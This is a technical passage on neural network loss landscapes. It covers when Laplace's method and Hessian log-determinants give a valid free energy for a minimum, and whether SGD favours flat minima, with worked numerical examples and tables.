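Frye and colleagues ran a version of Newton's method 100 times on a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. After 500 iterations, 14 per cent of the runs had a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰ and had probably found a critical point. Another 28 per cent had stalled in gradient-flat regions, and the rest had reached neither. One stalled run had a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, smaller than any value during ordinary training of the same network. Anyone using a loose cutoff on the gradient norm would have mistaken the point it reached for a critical point.

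One can detect the problem by measuring the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg/‖g‖². If it is close to zero while the gradient is not, the point is nearly gradient-flat. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, instead estimates the share of the squared gradient that lies in directions whose curvature is at most a thousandth of the largest. In one small network fitted to a single shape, this share reached 69 per cent partway through training and returned to zero by the end. More training may therefore resolve a stall of this kind.

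### Negative and near-zero eigenvalues

If any eigenvalue is negative, w₀ is not a minimum, and the Gaussian integral along that eigenvector diverges. The determinant can still be positive, because two negative eigenvalues multiply to a positive number, so the check requires the smallest eigenvalue. The Hessian of a million-parameter network has a trillion entries, but software can multiply it by a vector in about the time it takes to compute two gradients. The Lanczos method uses repeated products of this kind to estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

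In 2016 and 2017, Sagun and colleagues found that the Hessians of small networks have many eigenvalues near zero, a few large ones, and some negative ones much smaller in magnitude than the largest. Ghorbani and colleagues, among others, then applied Lanczos methods to image classifiers, where the number of large eigenvalues roughly matches the number of classes. In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), Xie, Tang and colleagues reported that the ranked eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law.

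Language models show the same pattern. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints of GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million parameters. The smallest eigenvalue stayed negative throughout training, and after warm-up its magnitude was mostly below a tenth of the largest eigenvalue. Both results are for the Hessian after the AdamW optimizer's rescaling of each parameter. Rescaling changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative, so the ordinary Hessian also has negative eigenvalues.

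Meterez and colleagues found relatively larger negative eigenvalues in their model. After Adam's rescaling, these were as large as the positive ones for training with batches of 64 sequences, and much larger for batches of 1,024. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is nearly inactive neurons, for which Adam divides by a number close to zero. Both papers report that negative eigenvalues persist, but they report different relative sizes. A negative eigenvalue of any size is enough to make the log-determinant fail.

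With 1,200 Lanczos steps, Meterez and colleagues could also resolve Hessian eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. At the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum began with about as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in the vocabulary (8,192). Beyond these, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−0.65), with no gap between steep and flat directions.

Measurements on the largest models are much coarser. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They used ten Lanczos steps and text from Wikipedia, and they call the result only indicative because they do not know the model's training data. *HessFormer* (2025) is also limited to about ten steps on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ten steps can reveal large negative eigenvalues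 but give little information about the billions of eigenvalues near zero.

Many of the near-zero eigenvalues come from symmetries. In a network without nonlinearities, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged. Each symmetry gives a direction of exactly zero curvature at a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, show that ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, break most of these symmetries only weakly, giving the formerly flat directions a small curvature. They rescaled the inputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 410,880 parameters to separate the effect of symmetry from that of low-variance data. They then found about 900 high-curvature directions, the number they had predicted from the data and the outputs.

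One symmetry remains exact with ReLU units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The classifier has 256 hidden units, so the Hessian of its unpenalized loss has at least 256 zero eigenvalues at any smooth critical point. Such networks therefore fail the positivity check, and this can be known without measuring the spectrum.

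Computing the Hessian from too little data can also distort the result. Cai and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue computed from a small batch is, on average, lower than that of the full Hessian. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that both the largest eigenvalue and the negative part of the spectrum grow as the sample shrinks from 1 per cent of the training data to 0.01 per cent. Repeating the calculation with more data can show whether the sample is large enough. Meterez and colleagues, for example, saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

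The opposite error occurs when a paper replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps only the part of the Hessian that cannot have negative eigenvalues. The spectrum then has no negative values whether or not the network is at a minimum, so their absence is not evidence of one.

In some small models, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian does turn out positive, as the expansion requires. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), it is negative while the loss is on a plateau, at about −0.005 in one setting, and rises to about 0.0001 after convergence. The estimate comes from 50 steps of an iterative method on batches of 512, so confirming the sign of a value this close to zero needs a more precise calculation. Even if the eigenvalue is positive, the quadratic approximation may be accurate only over a tiny region.

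### Kinks in the loss

The theorem in the previous section requires the loss to have four derivatives near the minimum, but a ReLU network's loss has a kink wherever the input to a unit changes sign for some example. Frye and colleagues point out that such losses need not have critical points. The simplest example is L(w) = |w|, whose gradient is undefined at its minimum, w = 0. The integral of exp(−n|w|) is 2/n, so this direction adds log n − log 2 nats to the free energy, and the coefficient of log n is 1 instead of the ½ for a quadratic minimum. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so a Hessian computed by automatic differentiation misses the narrow peak of exp(−n|w|) at zero.

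One can test for kinks with the second difference

[L_n(w₀ + εv) − 2L_n(w₀) + L_n(w₀ − εv)]/ε²

along a unit vector v, for several step sizes ε. For a smooth loss it settles to the curvature as ε shrinks, until rounding errors take over. At a kink it grows like 1/ε. Granziol and Juarev prove that for a twice-differentiable loss this quotient is a weighted average of the curvature between the two outer points. A useful step size is therefore close to the posterior width 1/√(nh), since the local free energy depends on the loss over that distance.

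The step size ε also affects whole spectra. In Granziol and Juarev's tests on a language model with 160 million parameters, distinct large eigenvalues appeared for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A result that changes with ε can come from rounding or higher derivatives, so it does not prove that there is a kink.

Averaging over many examples makes each kink smaller, because each example has weight 1/n. The loss can then look smooth at the scale of the posterior. But the Hessian at w₀ omits the bending at nearby kinks, so it can differ from the average curvature over the posterior width.

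### How fast n must grow with d

For well-behaved losses, the error of the Laplace formula is of order d²/n, as the previous section explained. Adding higher-order corrections allows more parameters. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, prove that with k correction terms the error in the log evidence is of order d^(k+2)/n^(k+1). With constants ignored, this gives the following limits for 50,000 examples:

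| Correction terms | Condition | Value of d at which the ratio reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d² much smaller than n | 224 |
| 1 | d³ much smaller than n² | 1,357 |
| 2 | d⁴ much smaller than n³ | 3,344 |

The expansion requires d to be much smaller than n, no matter how many corrections one adds. Under a Gaussian posterior, the total loss exceeds its minimum by d/2 on average, or d/(2n) per example. If d/n is not small, typical posterior samples are not close to the minimum, and derivatives at the minimum no longer determine the integral.

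Other theorems concern the posterior distribution itself, which Laplace's method approximates by a Gaussian. They measure the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) gives an upper bound of order d/√n. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) proves a lower bound of the same order for a particular example, so any general theorem must require n to be much larger than d². The bounds in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) shrink like 1/√n when d is fixed. They can be computed for a finite data set, which allows a direct check on a small model.

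Kühn and Rosenow's classifier has 410,880 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Its d/n is about 8, so it does not meet even the least strict of these conditions. Its d²/n is about 3.4 million.

Language models can have more training tokens than parameters. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens. If each token counts as an example, d/n is 0.056, but d²/n is 9.4 million. Katsevich and Katsevich's formula would then require six correction terms to bring the error below one nat, again ignoring constants. Nobody can compute these terms for a network this size, because they involve very high-order derivatives in 168 million dimensions. The theorem also assumes a single minimum with a positive definite Hessian, which this model does not have.

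A prior can reduce the effective number of parameters. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, bounds the error of the Laplace approximation in terms of an effective dimension, which depends on the data and the prior and can be small even when d is huge. For a Gaussian prior, the soft rank Σ nh_i/(nh_i + α) is a natural measure of effective dimension.

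Suppose a network has 410,880 parameters, and nh_i/α is 1,000 in 900 directions and 0.001 in all the others. The soft rank is then about 1,300. Using it in place of d lowers d²/n from 3.4 million to 34, but even 34 does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate.

### A nearly flat direction

Even a smooth loss with one parameter and a positive second derivative can violate the quadratic approximation. Take

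L(w) = ½hw² + w⁴

With only the quadratic term, the posterior has width 1/√(nh). At that distance from the minimum, the quadratic term of the total loss is ½ and the quartic term is n/(nh)² = 1/(nh²). The quadratic approximation is therefore adequate only if nh² is much larger than 1, which is a far stricter condition than h > 0.

With h = 0.001 and n = 10,000, nh² is 0.01. The quadratic gives a width of 0.32, but at w = 0.32 the quartic term has already raised the total loss by 100 nats. Laplace's method gives √(2π/10) = 0.793 for the integral of exp(−nL), while the exact value is 0.178. The approximation overstates the effective width by a factor of 4.4 and makes the free energy 1.49 nats too low. Other values of h, again with 10,000 examples, give:

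| h | nh² | Actual error in nats | First correction, 3/(nh²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.48 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2.63 | 30,000 |

The last column is the 1/n correction from the previous section. It works in the first two rows but is useless in the last two, so a large first correction is a warning rather than an estimate of the error. More data would eventually help, but for h = 0.001, nh² reaches 100 only with 100 million examples. For h = 0.0001, the smallest eigenvalue in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, that would take 10 billion examples if the fourth-order term were as large as in this example.

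An error of 1.49 nats in one direction is small beside a loss term of thousands, but a network can have many nearly flat directions. If 1,000 of them behave like this one and do not interact, the errors add up to about 1,490 nats. They cancel in a comparison of two minima only if both minima have matching sets of such directions. Otherwise the minimum with more of them wrongly gains about 1.5 nats for each extra one. Laplace's method then exaggerates the advantage of the flatter minimum, which the log-determinant is supposed to measure. The bias can also go the other way, since a strong cubic term can make the true volume larger than the Gaussian one.

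One can test a real network that has passed the eigenvalue check by drawing displacements u from a Gaussian with covariance (nH)⁻¹ and comparing the actual rise in total loss, n[L_n(w₀ + u) − L_n(w₀)], with the predicted rise, (n/2)uᵀHu. In the example with h = 0.001, the predicted rise averages 0.5 nats and the actual rise averages 300.5. When sampling in all directions takes too much compute, one can evaluate the loss at a distance of 1/√(nh_i) along individual eigenvectors, including some of the flattest available.

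Tests on language models have so far examined the path of training instead. Cai and colleagues simulated further training on a local quadratic approximation of their models' loss. The simulation diverged at every learning rate because the quadratic had negative eigenvalues, while real training remained stable. Meterez and colleagues used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which avoids that divergence. Starting 90 per cent of the way through training, their quadratic predicted the further decrease in loss to within 10 per cent over at least another 8.4 per cent of the token budget. From early checkpoints, it failed almost immediately.

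This is good evidence that a quadratic can describe late training, but computing the local free energy requires much greater accuracy. An error of 0.001 nats per token becomes 3 million nats over 3 billion tokens. The integral also covers displacements in every direction, including flat ones in which the optimizer hardly moves.

### What to do when a check fails

If the gradient is not zero but all eigenvalues are positive, one can train for longer or subtract n Σ_i g_i²/(2h_i) from the result. The subtraction is safe only if the quadratic approximation holds as far as the minimum it predicts.

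Adding a Gaussian prior of precision α can correct negative or very small eigenvalues, because it adds α to every eigenvalue of the summed loss's Hessian. All eigenvalues become positive once α exceeds n times the magnitude of the mean loss's most negative eigenvalue, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a smallest eigenvalue of −0.005, α must exceed 50, so each weight's prior standard deviation must be below 0.14. The gradient check then applies to the penalized loss, so a network trained without that penalty will usually fail it.

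A prior strong enough to make the formula accurate may also determine the result. In the nearly flat example, reducing the error from 1.49 to 0.026 nats requires α = 990, which gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.032, about a third of the width of 0.1 that the data alone would allow. The free energy is accurate for that prior but contains little information about the flatness of the original loss.

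The same caution applies to shifting the spectrum upwards until no eigenvalue is negative. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* legitimately uses such a shift to bound the trace of the Hessian's square root from above. In a log-determinant, however, a shift of 0.005 raises the contribution of an eigenvalue of 0.000001 by 4.3 nats, and a large network has very many eigenvalues of that size.

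A paper can also restrict its claim by reporting the curvature of the well-determined directions, or of a checkpoint that is not a minimum, without calling the result a free energy or a posterior probability. Claims based on damping or truncation, which a later section covers, should be restricted in the same way because these methods modify or discard the small eigenvalues. When d²/n is large but the other checks succeed, only a numerical comparison can support the formula.

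Zero eigenvalues that come from the structure of the model require a different expansion, because more data will not remove them. In the example with h = 0, the posterior width shrinks as n^(−1/4), and the coefficient of log n in the free energy is ¼ instead of ½.

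## Comparing two minima of the same network

Suppose that two minima of one network, trained on the same data, both pass the checks in the previous section: the gradient is zero, every eigenvalue is positive, and d² is much smaller than n. Call the flatter minimum A and the sharper one B, and let Δ stand for the value at A minus the value at B. The minima share n and d, so (d/2) log n and the 2π term cancel, and the expansion gives

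ΔF = nΔL_n + ½Δ log det H − Δ log φ

A negative ΔF favours A. Under a Gaussian prior with precision α, the last term, −Δ log φ, equals (α/2)(‖w_A‖² − ‖w_B‖²). The log n terms cancel for regular minima, but may not for singular ones, which can differ in λ, the coefficient of log n.

### The break-even sample size

Let the network have 100 parameters. Every eigenvalue at A is a tenth of its counterpart at B, the loss at A is higher by 0.001 nats per example, and the prior densities are equal. Each direction contributes ½ log 10, or 1.15 nats, in A's favour, and the loss contributes 0.001n nats against it:

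ΔF = 0.001n − 115.1

The flatter minimum therefore has the lower free energy until n reaches about 115,000.

| n | Loss term | Log-determinant term | ΔF | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −115.1 | −105.1 | 5 × 10⁴⁵ to 1 for A |
| 100,000 | 100 | −115.1 | −15.1 | 3.7 million to 1 for A |
| 115,129 | 115.1 | −115.1 | 0 | Even |
| 130,000 | 130 | −115.1 | 14.9 | 2.9 million to 1 for B |
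| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | −115.1 | 884.9 | 2 × 10³⁸⁴ to 1 for B |

The switch between the minima is abrupt, with odds closer than 20 to 1 only between about 112,000 and 118,000 examples. At the break-even point, d²/n is 0.09, so for a well-behaved loss the expansion's error is small compared with the two terms, which are 115 nats each.

The other terms can move the break-even point a long way. If α is 1 and the squared length of A's weight vector exceeds B's by 20, the prior reduces A's advantage by 10 nats and the break-even point falls to about 105,000. If instead only one of the 100 eigenvalues is ten times smaller at A, it falls to 1,151.

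The table also holds the loss gap fixed as n changes, but in practice nΔL_n is a sum of per-example differences that varies between data sets. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, their sum over 115,000 examples has a standard deviation of 34 nats, so the favoured minimum can easily differ between two samples of that size.

### When parameters and data grow together

In the example, A loses its advantage when there are 1,151 training examples per parameter. Suppose a network has ten times as many parameters but the same loss gap and the same tenfold difference in every eigenvalue. Its break-even point is then ten times higher. What matters is the ratio of n to d, and *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* builds its theory on this ratio. For N parameters and P examples (d and n in the notation used here),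 Zhang, Saxe, Advani and Lee define the effective free energy of a minimum as

u + (N/P)(h − s)

The energy u is the average training error, and h is the weight-decay penalty divided by the number of parameters. The entropy s is −(1/2N) Σ log λ_i, where the λ_i are the Hessian's eigenvalues. Multiplying the expression by P gives the free energy up to terms that are equal at every minimum. The ratio N/P acts as a temperature. Entropy matters more at higher temperatures, so when there are fewer examples per parameter, a wide minimum can make up for a larger difference in training error.

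With N fixed, the entropy term becomes negligible as P grows, and the minimum with the lowest training error has the lowest free energy. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues instead let N and P grow together at a fixed ratio. If the logarithms of the eigenvalues keep the same typical size, their sum grows in proportion to N. The total entropy term then grows as fast as the total training error, so more data does not make it negligible. In the example above, A's advantage is 15.1 nats with 100 parameters and 100,000 examples, and about 15,100 nats with a thousand times as many of both.

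This argument gives the size of the entropy term but does not prove the whole formula accurate. If d/n is fixed, d²/n grows in proportion to d, so the corrections to Laplace's method can be as large as the entropy term. The paper treats the approximation as justified in this limit, but the later theorems of Katsevich and Katsevich require d to be much smaller than n. The ranking of two minima could still be right if their corrections are similar.

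### The CIFAR-10 experiment of 2018

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues tested the theory on a network small enough to compute its whole Hessian. It had 1,320 parameters and three hidden layers of ten units, and was trained to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They used only 500 training images so that every run could fit them perfectly. The energy was therefore close to zero at every minimum, and the minima differed mainly in entropy.

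They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in batches of 50 with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, and with a form of Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the full gradient. The added noise had a separately estimated variance for each weight but no correlation between weights. They made 50 runs from random starting weights and continued each with steepest descent until every component of the gradient was below 0.00003.

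About 10 per cent of the eigenvalues were still negative, though small. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues used the most negative one as a guide to the numerical error and discarded every eigenvalue below its magnitude. This cutoff differs from run to run, so two minima can be left with different numbers of eigenvalues, and the terms that should cancel between them then no longer cancel exactly.

On average, SGD reached minima with higher entropy than either alternative. Among the SGD runs, those with higher entropy tended to have lower error on 2,000 test images. The control for the first finding may be flawed because the Langevin update, as printed, does not multiply the noise by the learning rate of 0.1. This would make the noise ten times as large as that of SGD, although the text describes the two as equal.

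In a companion study of linear networks, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues suggest another explanation for the second finding. In networks with ten inputs and seven hidden units, trained on five examples, the test error correlated with both the entropy and the total size of the weights. When they started the two layers with weights of very unequal size, the correlation with entropy weakened but the correlation with weight size did not. They conclude that high-entropy solutions do well in these networks because their weights are small. Weight size belongs to the prior term h in the free energy, so a correlation between entropy and test error does not by itself show that width is the cause.

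### The Occam factor and the random-guessing baseline

Smith and Le reach the same trade-off through the evidence, using a version of MacKay's Occam factor. For a Gaussian prior and the average-loss eigenvalues h_i, it is

Π_i √(α/(nh_i + α))

Each factor is the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width along one direction. In the 100-parameter example, with nh_i much larger than α, A's Occam factor is 10⁵⁰ times B's, while the likelihood at B is e^(0.001n) times the likelihood at A. These two ratios are equal when n, the number of examples, is 115,129.

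Their test uses logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer, which here has 784 weights and a bias. They trained it on 800 MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones, first with the true labels and then with random ones. For each set of labels, they tried a range of regularization strengths α and compared the evidence at each with that of the null model, which guesses at random.

With weak regularization, the classifier fitted the random labels perfectly, with a training loss close to zero, but its loss on test images was very large. The evidence, calculated from the training set alone, favoured the null model at every value of α.

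With the true labels, the result depended on α. Under weak regularization, the evidence again favoured the null model because the classifier, though accurate on the test images, was overconfident and had a high test loss. At intermediate values the evidence favoured the classifier, and at very strong regularization the two models became equal. The evidence was highest at about the α where the test loss was lowest.

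This is good evidence that the free energy can be used to detect a model that has only memorized its labels, and to choose a prior. But the experiment compares different labels and priors, so it provides no evidence about flat and sharp minima. The regularized loss of logistic regression is convex and has a single minimum for each α. Smith and Le found that small batches had no advantage in linear models, which they attributed to there being no sharp minima to avoid. They could not compute the Bayesian evidence for deep networks, so they relied on a result of Krueger and colleagues (2017), who found that training on random labels raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

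### Posterior preference and training preference

A region's posterior probability is, by definition, proportional to exp(−F_n(B)), so regions with lower local free energy are more probable. Smith and Le show in an appendix that a sampler drawing from the posterior will therefore land near each minimum with probability proportional to its local evidence. Whether SGD is also more likely to end up in regions of low free energy depends on its noise and on how long it runs.

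Langevin dynamics with equal noise in every direction is one such sampler. After a long enough run, it visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−C/T), where C is the summed loss plus the weight-decay penalty and the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. At T = 1 this is the posterior. At other temperatures the loss term is divided by T while the ratio of widths stays the same, so the break-even point in the example becomes 115,129 × T. At T = 10, the flatter minimum would be more probable until n reached about 1.15 million.

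The noise in SGD comes from estimating the gradient on a random batch. Smith and Le derive a noise scale of approximately εn/b for learning rate ε, training set size n and batch size b. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at all weights, SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to this scale. Halving the batch size would then double the break-even point. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses a similar approximation, which assumes small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and a gradient covariance that changes slowly with the weights.

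Smith and Le acknowledge that real SGD noise is neither constant nor equal in all directions, but argue from experiments that its effect is similar. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. In further runs with more data, it also rose in proportion to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. These results support the view that the noise scale is what matters. But Smith and Le did not measure their networks' curvature or evidence, so they did not show that smaller batches led to minima of lower free energy. Adding weight decay also removed much of the small-batch advantage.

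Zhang, Saxe and colleagues argue that SGD leaves narrow basins easily and stays in wide ones because it takes its largest random steps in the steepest directions. Near a minimum, the covariance of SGD's noise is proportional to the average outer product of the per-example gradients. They equate this average with the Fisher information, and that in turn with the Hessian.

### How closely the noise follows the curvature

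Later measurements support this alignment but not the exact equality. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the equality holds only if the model's label probabilities match those of the data. Training labels are fixed, so a classifier would have to give each of them probability one, which a softmax classifier with finite weights cannot do.

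In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the noise nevertheless lines up well with the Hessian's eigenvectors. The correlation between the noise in different directions averaged about 0.07, compared with 0.2 after a random rotation. Within individual fully connected layers, the noise variance grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2 that was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy.

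The exponent determines how the weights spread out around a minimum. In a quadratic bowl, if the noise variance along a direction of curvature h is proportional to h^p, the variance of the weights along it settles in proportion to h^(p−1). Compare a direction of curvature 100 with one of curvature 1:

| Exponent p | Weight variance in the steep direction, relative to the flat one |
|---|---|
| 0 (equal noise in all directions) | 1/100 |
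| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 |

The posterior also has a ratio of 1/100, so it matches only the first row. With the exponents Zhang, Yang and Tu measured, SGD spreads at least as far in steep directions as in flat ones, so even within a single basin its weights are not distributed like posterior samples.

Even if SGD does not minimize this free energy, it may minimize another. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimizes U − TS. Here U stands for the training loss averaged over the weights that SGD visits, and S measures how widely those weights are spread, as an entropy. The temperature T rises with the learning rate. If p is 1 and the noise has the same overall strength at every minimum, S is the same at all of them, but the noise raises the average loss in proportion to the trace of the Hessian. Under this hypothesis, SGD would then favour minima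 with a small trace rather than a small determinant. Balsubramani cites a related result that SGD's long-run distribution minimizes a free energy, but the energy term equals the training loss only if the noise is the same in all directions.

### Whether SGD ends in flatter minima

Recent experiments show that SGD tends to reach flatter minima in some settings. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interrupted SGD at different times while training a small network on MNIST, then continued from each point with full-batch gradient descent, which descends into the nearest valley. Later interruptions led to flatter valleys with lower test loss, until a "freezing" time after which SGD stayed in one valley. Larger learning rates and smaller batches delayed the freezing and led to flatter final valleys.

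They measure flatness by the inverse geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues, which resembles a log-determinant over those ten directions and omits the rest. They also attribute part of the increase in flatness to the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. This symmetry would affect all the continuations similarly, so it does not explain why later ones ended in flatter valleys.

To explain the preference, Yang and colleagues analyze a loss with two valleys of equal depth and noise proportional to the Hessian. If the sharper valley has r times the curvature of the flatter one, Laplace's method gives odds of √r to 1 for the flatter valley. In their model, the odds at a fixed stage of training are approximately

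√r · exp(barrier/T_flat − barrier/T_sharp)

The barrier is the height SGD must overcome to leave either valley, and T_flat and T_sharp are the noise temperatures inside them. The flatter valley has the lower temperature, so SGD leaves it less often. With r = 4 and a barrier three times T_sharp, the odds in favor of the flatter valley exceed 10,000 to 1, compared with Laplace odds of 2 to 1. Noise that increases with curvature can therefore favor flat minima much more strongly than the posterior does.

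Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* They analyze linear networks with several layers and outputs, which have infinitely many minima with the same loss. They use an earlier result that, at small learning rates, SGD approximately minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the squared batch gradient. Of these minima, SGD then converges to the one where the gradient varies least between batches. This is the flattest minimum, measured by the trace of the Hessian, only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs.

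When label noise differs between outputs, SGD moves to a sharper minimum. In a network with many layers and two outputs whose noise differs tenfold in standard deviation, the trace is about three times the smallest possible value, and it grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal. Xu and colleagues found that switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening in their linear network. In ordinary multilayer networks, recurrent networks and transformers, they found that more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions.

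This rules out a universal preference for a small trace, at least in their model. It doesn't show how the log-determinant changes, since a larger trace can occur with an equal or smaller determinant. The theory covers only small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues suggest that very large ones might suppress the sharpening.

### Whether SGD runs long enough to choose

The posterior odds between two minima apply to a sampler that has had time to move between them many times. In Yang and colleagues' model, SGD stops crossing between valleys partway through training, so where it ends up depends on when the crossings stop. At any fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. But stronger noise also keeps SGD crossing until a later stage, when that preference is stronger. The second effect is larger, so stronger noise makes SGD more likely to end in the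 flatter valley.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which noiseless training can remain in a local minimum forever, while a posterior sampler with very weak noise eventually leaves it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can also get stuck along flat directions.

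*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) includes this limited movement in its theory. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that late in training, the weights of small networks move away from their starting point more slowly than they would under ordinary random motion. In their model, the long-run distribution within a region is a tempered posterior, with a temperature that depends on how easily SGD can move there. The derivation assumes large batches and late noise that is equally strong in all directions. The assumption about noise is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Zhang, Yang and Tu.

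SGD and the posterior agree most closely when we compare functions instead of minima. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network a million times on 10,000 MNIST images labelled as odd or even. They recorded how each trained network classified 100 test images, and treated each pattern of 100 labels as one function. For the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide Bayesian network.

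There are about 10³⁰ possible patterns, yet 913 of them accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. A pattern's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, of its probability under the posterior. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalize well mainly because simple functions occupy far more of the parameter space, and that SGD's special properties have a smaller effect. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who found larger differences in performance when they sampled the posterior of finite networks directly.

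The probability of a pattern of labels is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce it, spread over many minima. SGD could therefore match the posterior over patterns and still differ from it in how often it reaches each of two minima that produce the same pattern. Testing this would require measuring each minimum's local free energy and how often SGD reaches it, and Mingard and colleagues measured neither.

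## Computing a usable number from the Hessian's eigenvalues

A Gaussian prior with precision α keeps the log-determinant term finite even if H has zero eigenvalues. The penalized total loss, nL_n(w) + (α/2)‖w‖², has the Hessian nH + αI, where I is the identity matrix. Laplace's method at the minimum ŵ of this loss gives

F_n(B) ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (α/2)‖ŵ‖² + C

C = ½ log det(I + nH/α) = ½ Σ_i log(1 + nh_i/α)

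We call C the complexity, or the damped log-determinant. It is minus the logarithm of the Occam factor in Smith and Le's form. The posterior is as wide as the prior in a direction of zero curvature, so that direction adds nothing to C. H is still the Hessian of the unpenalized loss, so it can have negative eigenvalues at ŵ, but C is finite as long as every eigenvalue is above −α/n.

The estimate can be finite and still be wrong, because it assumes the quadratic approximation holds over a distance of about 1/√(nh_i + α) in each direction. In a flat direction, where nh_i is much smaller than α, this distance is about 1/√α, the full width of the prior.

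The value of α also depends on how the training code defines weight decay. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) gives the complexity as ½ log det(F/λ + I), where F is the Fisher information matrix and λ is the weight-decay coefficient on the average loss. This λ equals α/n, so if λ stays fixed while the data set grows, α grows in proportion to n, and C stays the same for a given spectrum.

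### The trace, the soft rank and (d/2) log n

Several common flatness measures are limits or derivatives of C. Each direction contributes ½ log(1 + x) to C, where x = nh_i/α is the curvature from the data divided by the curvature from the prior.

When x is small, log(1 + x) is close to x, and the sum becomes

C ≈ (n/2α) Σ_i h_i = (n/2α) tr H

The trace of the Hessian thus measures complexity when the data hardly constrain any direction. Since log(1 + x) is never larger than x, the trace formula is also an upper bound on C if no eigenvalue is negative.

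To see how C grows with the amount of data, hold the eigenvalues fixed and differentiate with respect to log n:

dC/d(log n) = ½ Σ_i nh_i/(nh_i + α)

The sum on the right is the soft rank, which MacKay called the effective number of parameters. Each direction adds almost 1 to the sum if the data determine it much more strongly than the prior does, ½ if the two are equally strong, and almost 0 if the prior is much stronger. As α goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of H.

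If x is large in every direction, the 1 inside the logarithm is negligible:

C ≈ (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log α

This is the undamped expansion from earlier sections, and its soft rank is d.

### A spectrum with 1,000 eigenvalues

In this example, a network has 1,000 parameters, with α = 1 and n = 10,000. Its Hessian has 10 eigenvalues of 1, 90 of 10⁻⁴ and 900 of 10⁻⁸.

| Eigenvalues | nh_i/α | Complexity C (nats) | Soft rank | Trace approximation (nats) |
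|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1 | 10,000 | 46.05 | 10.00 | 50,000 |
| 90 of 0.0001 | 1 | 31.19 | 45.00 | 45 |
| 900 of 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| All 1,000 | | 77.29 | 55.09 | 50,045 |

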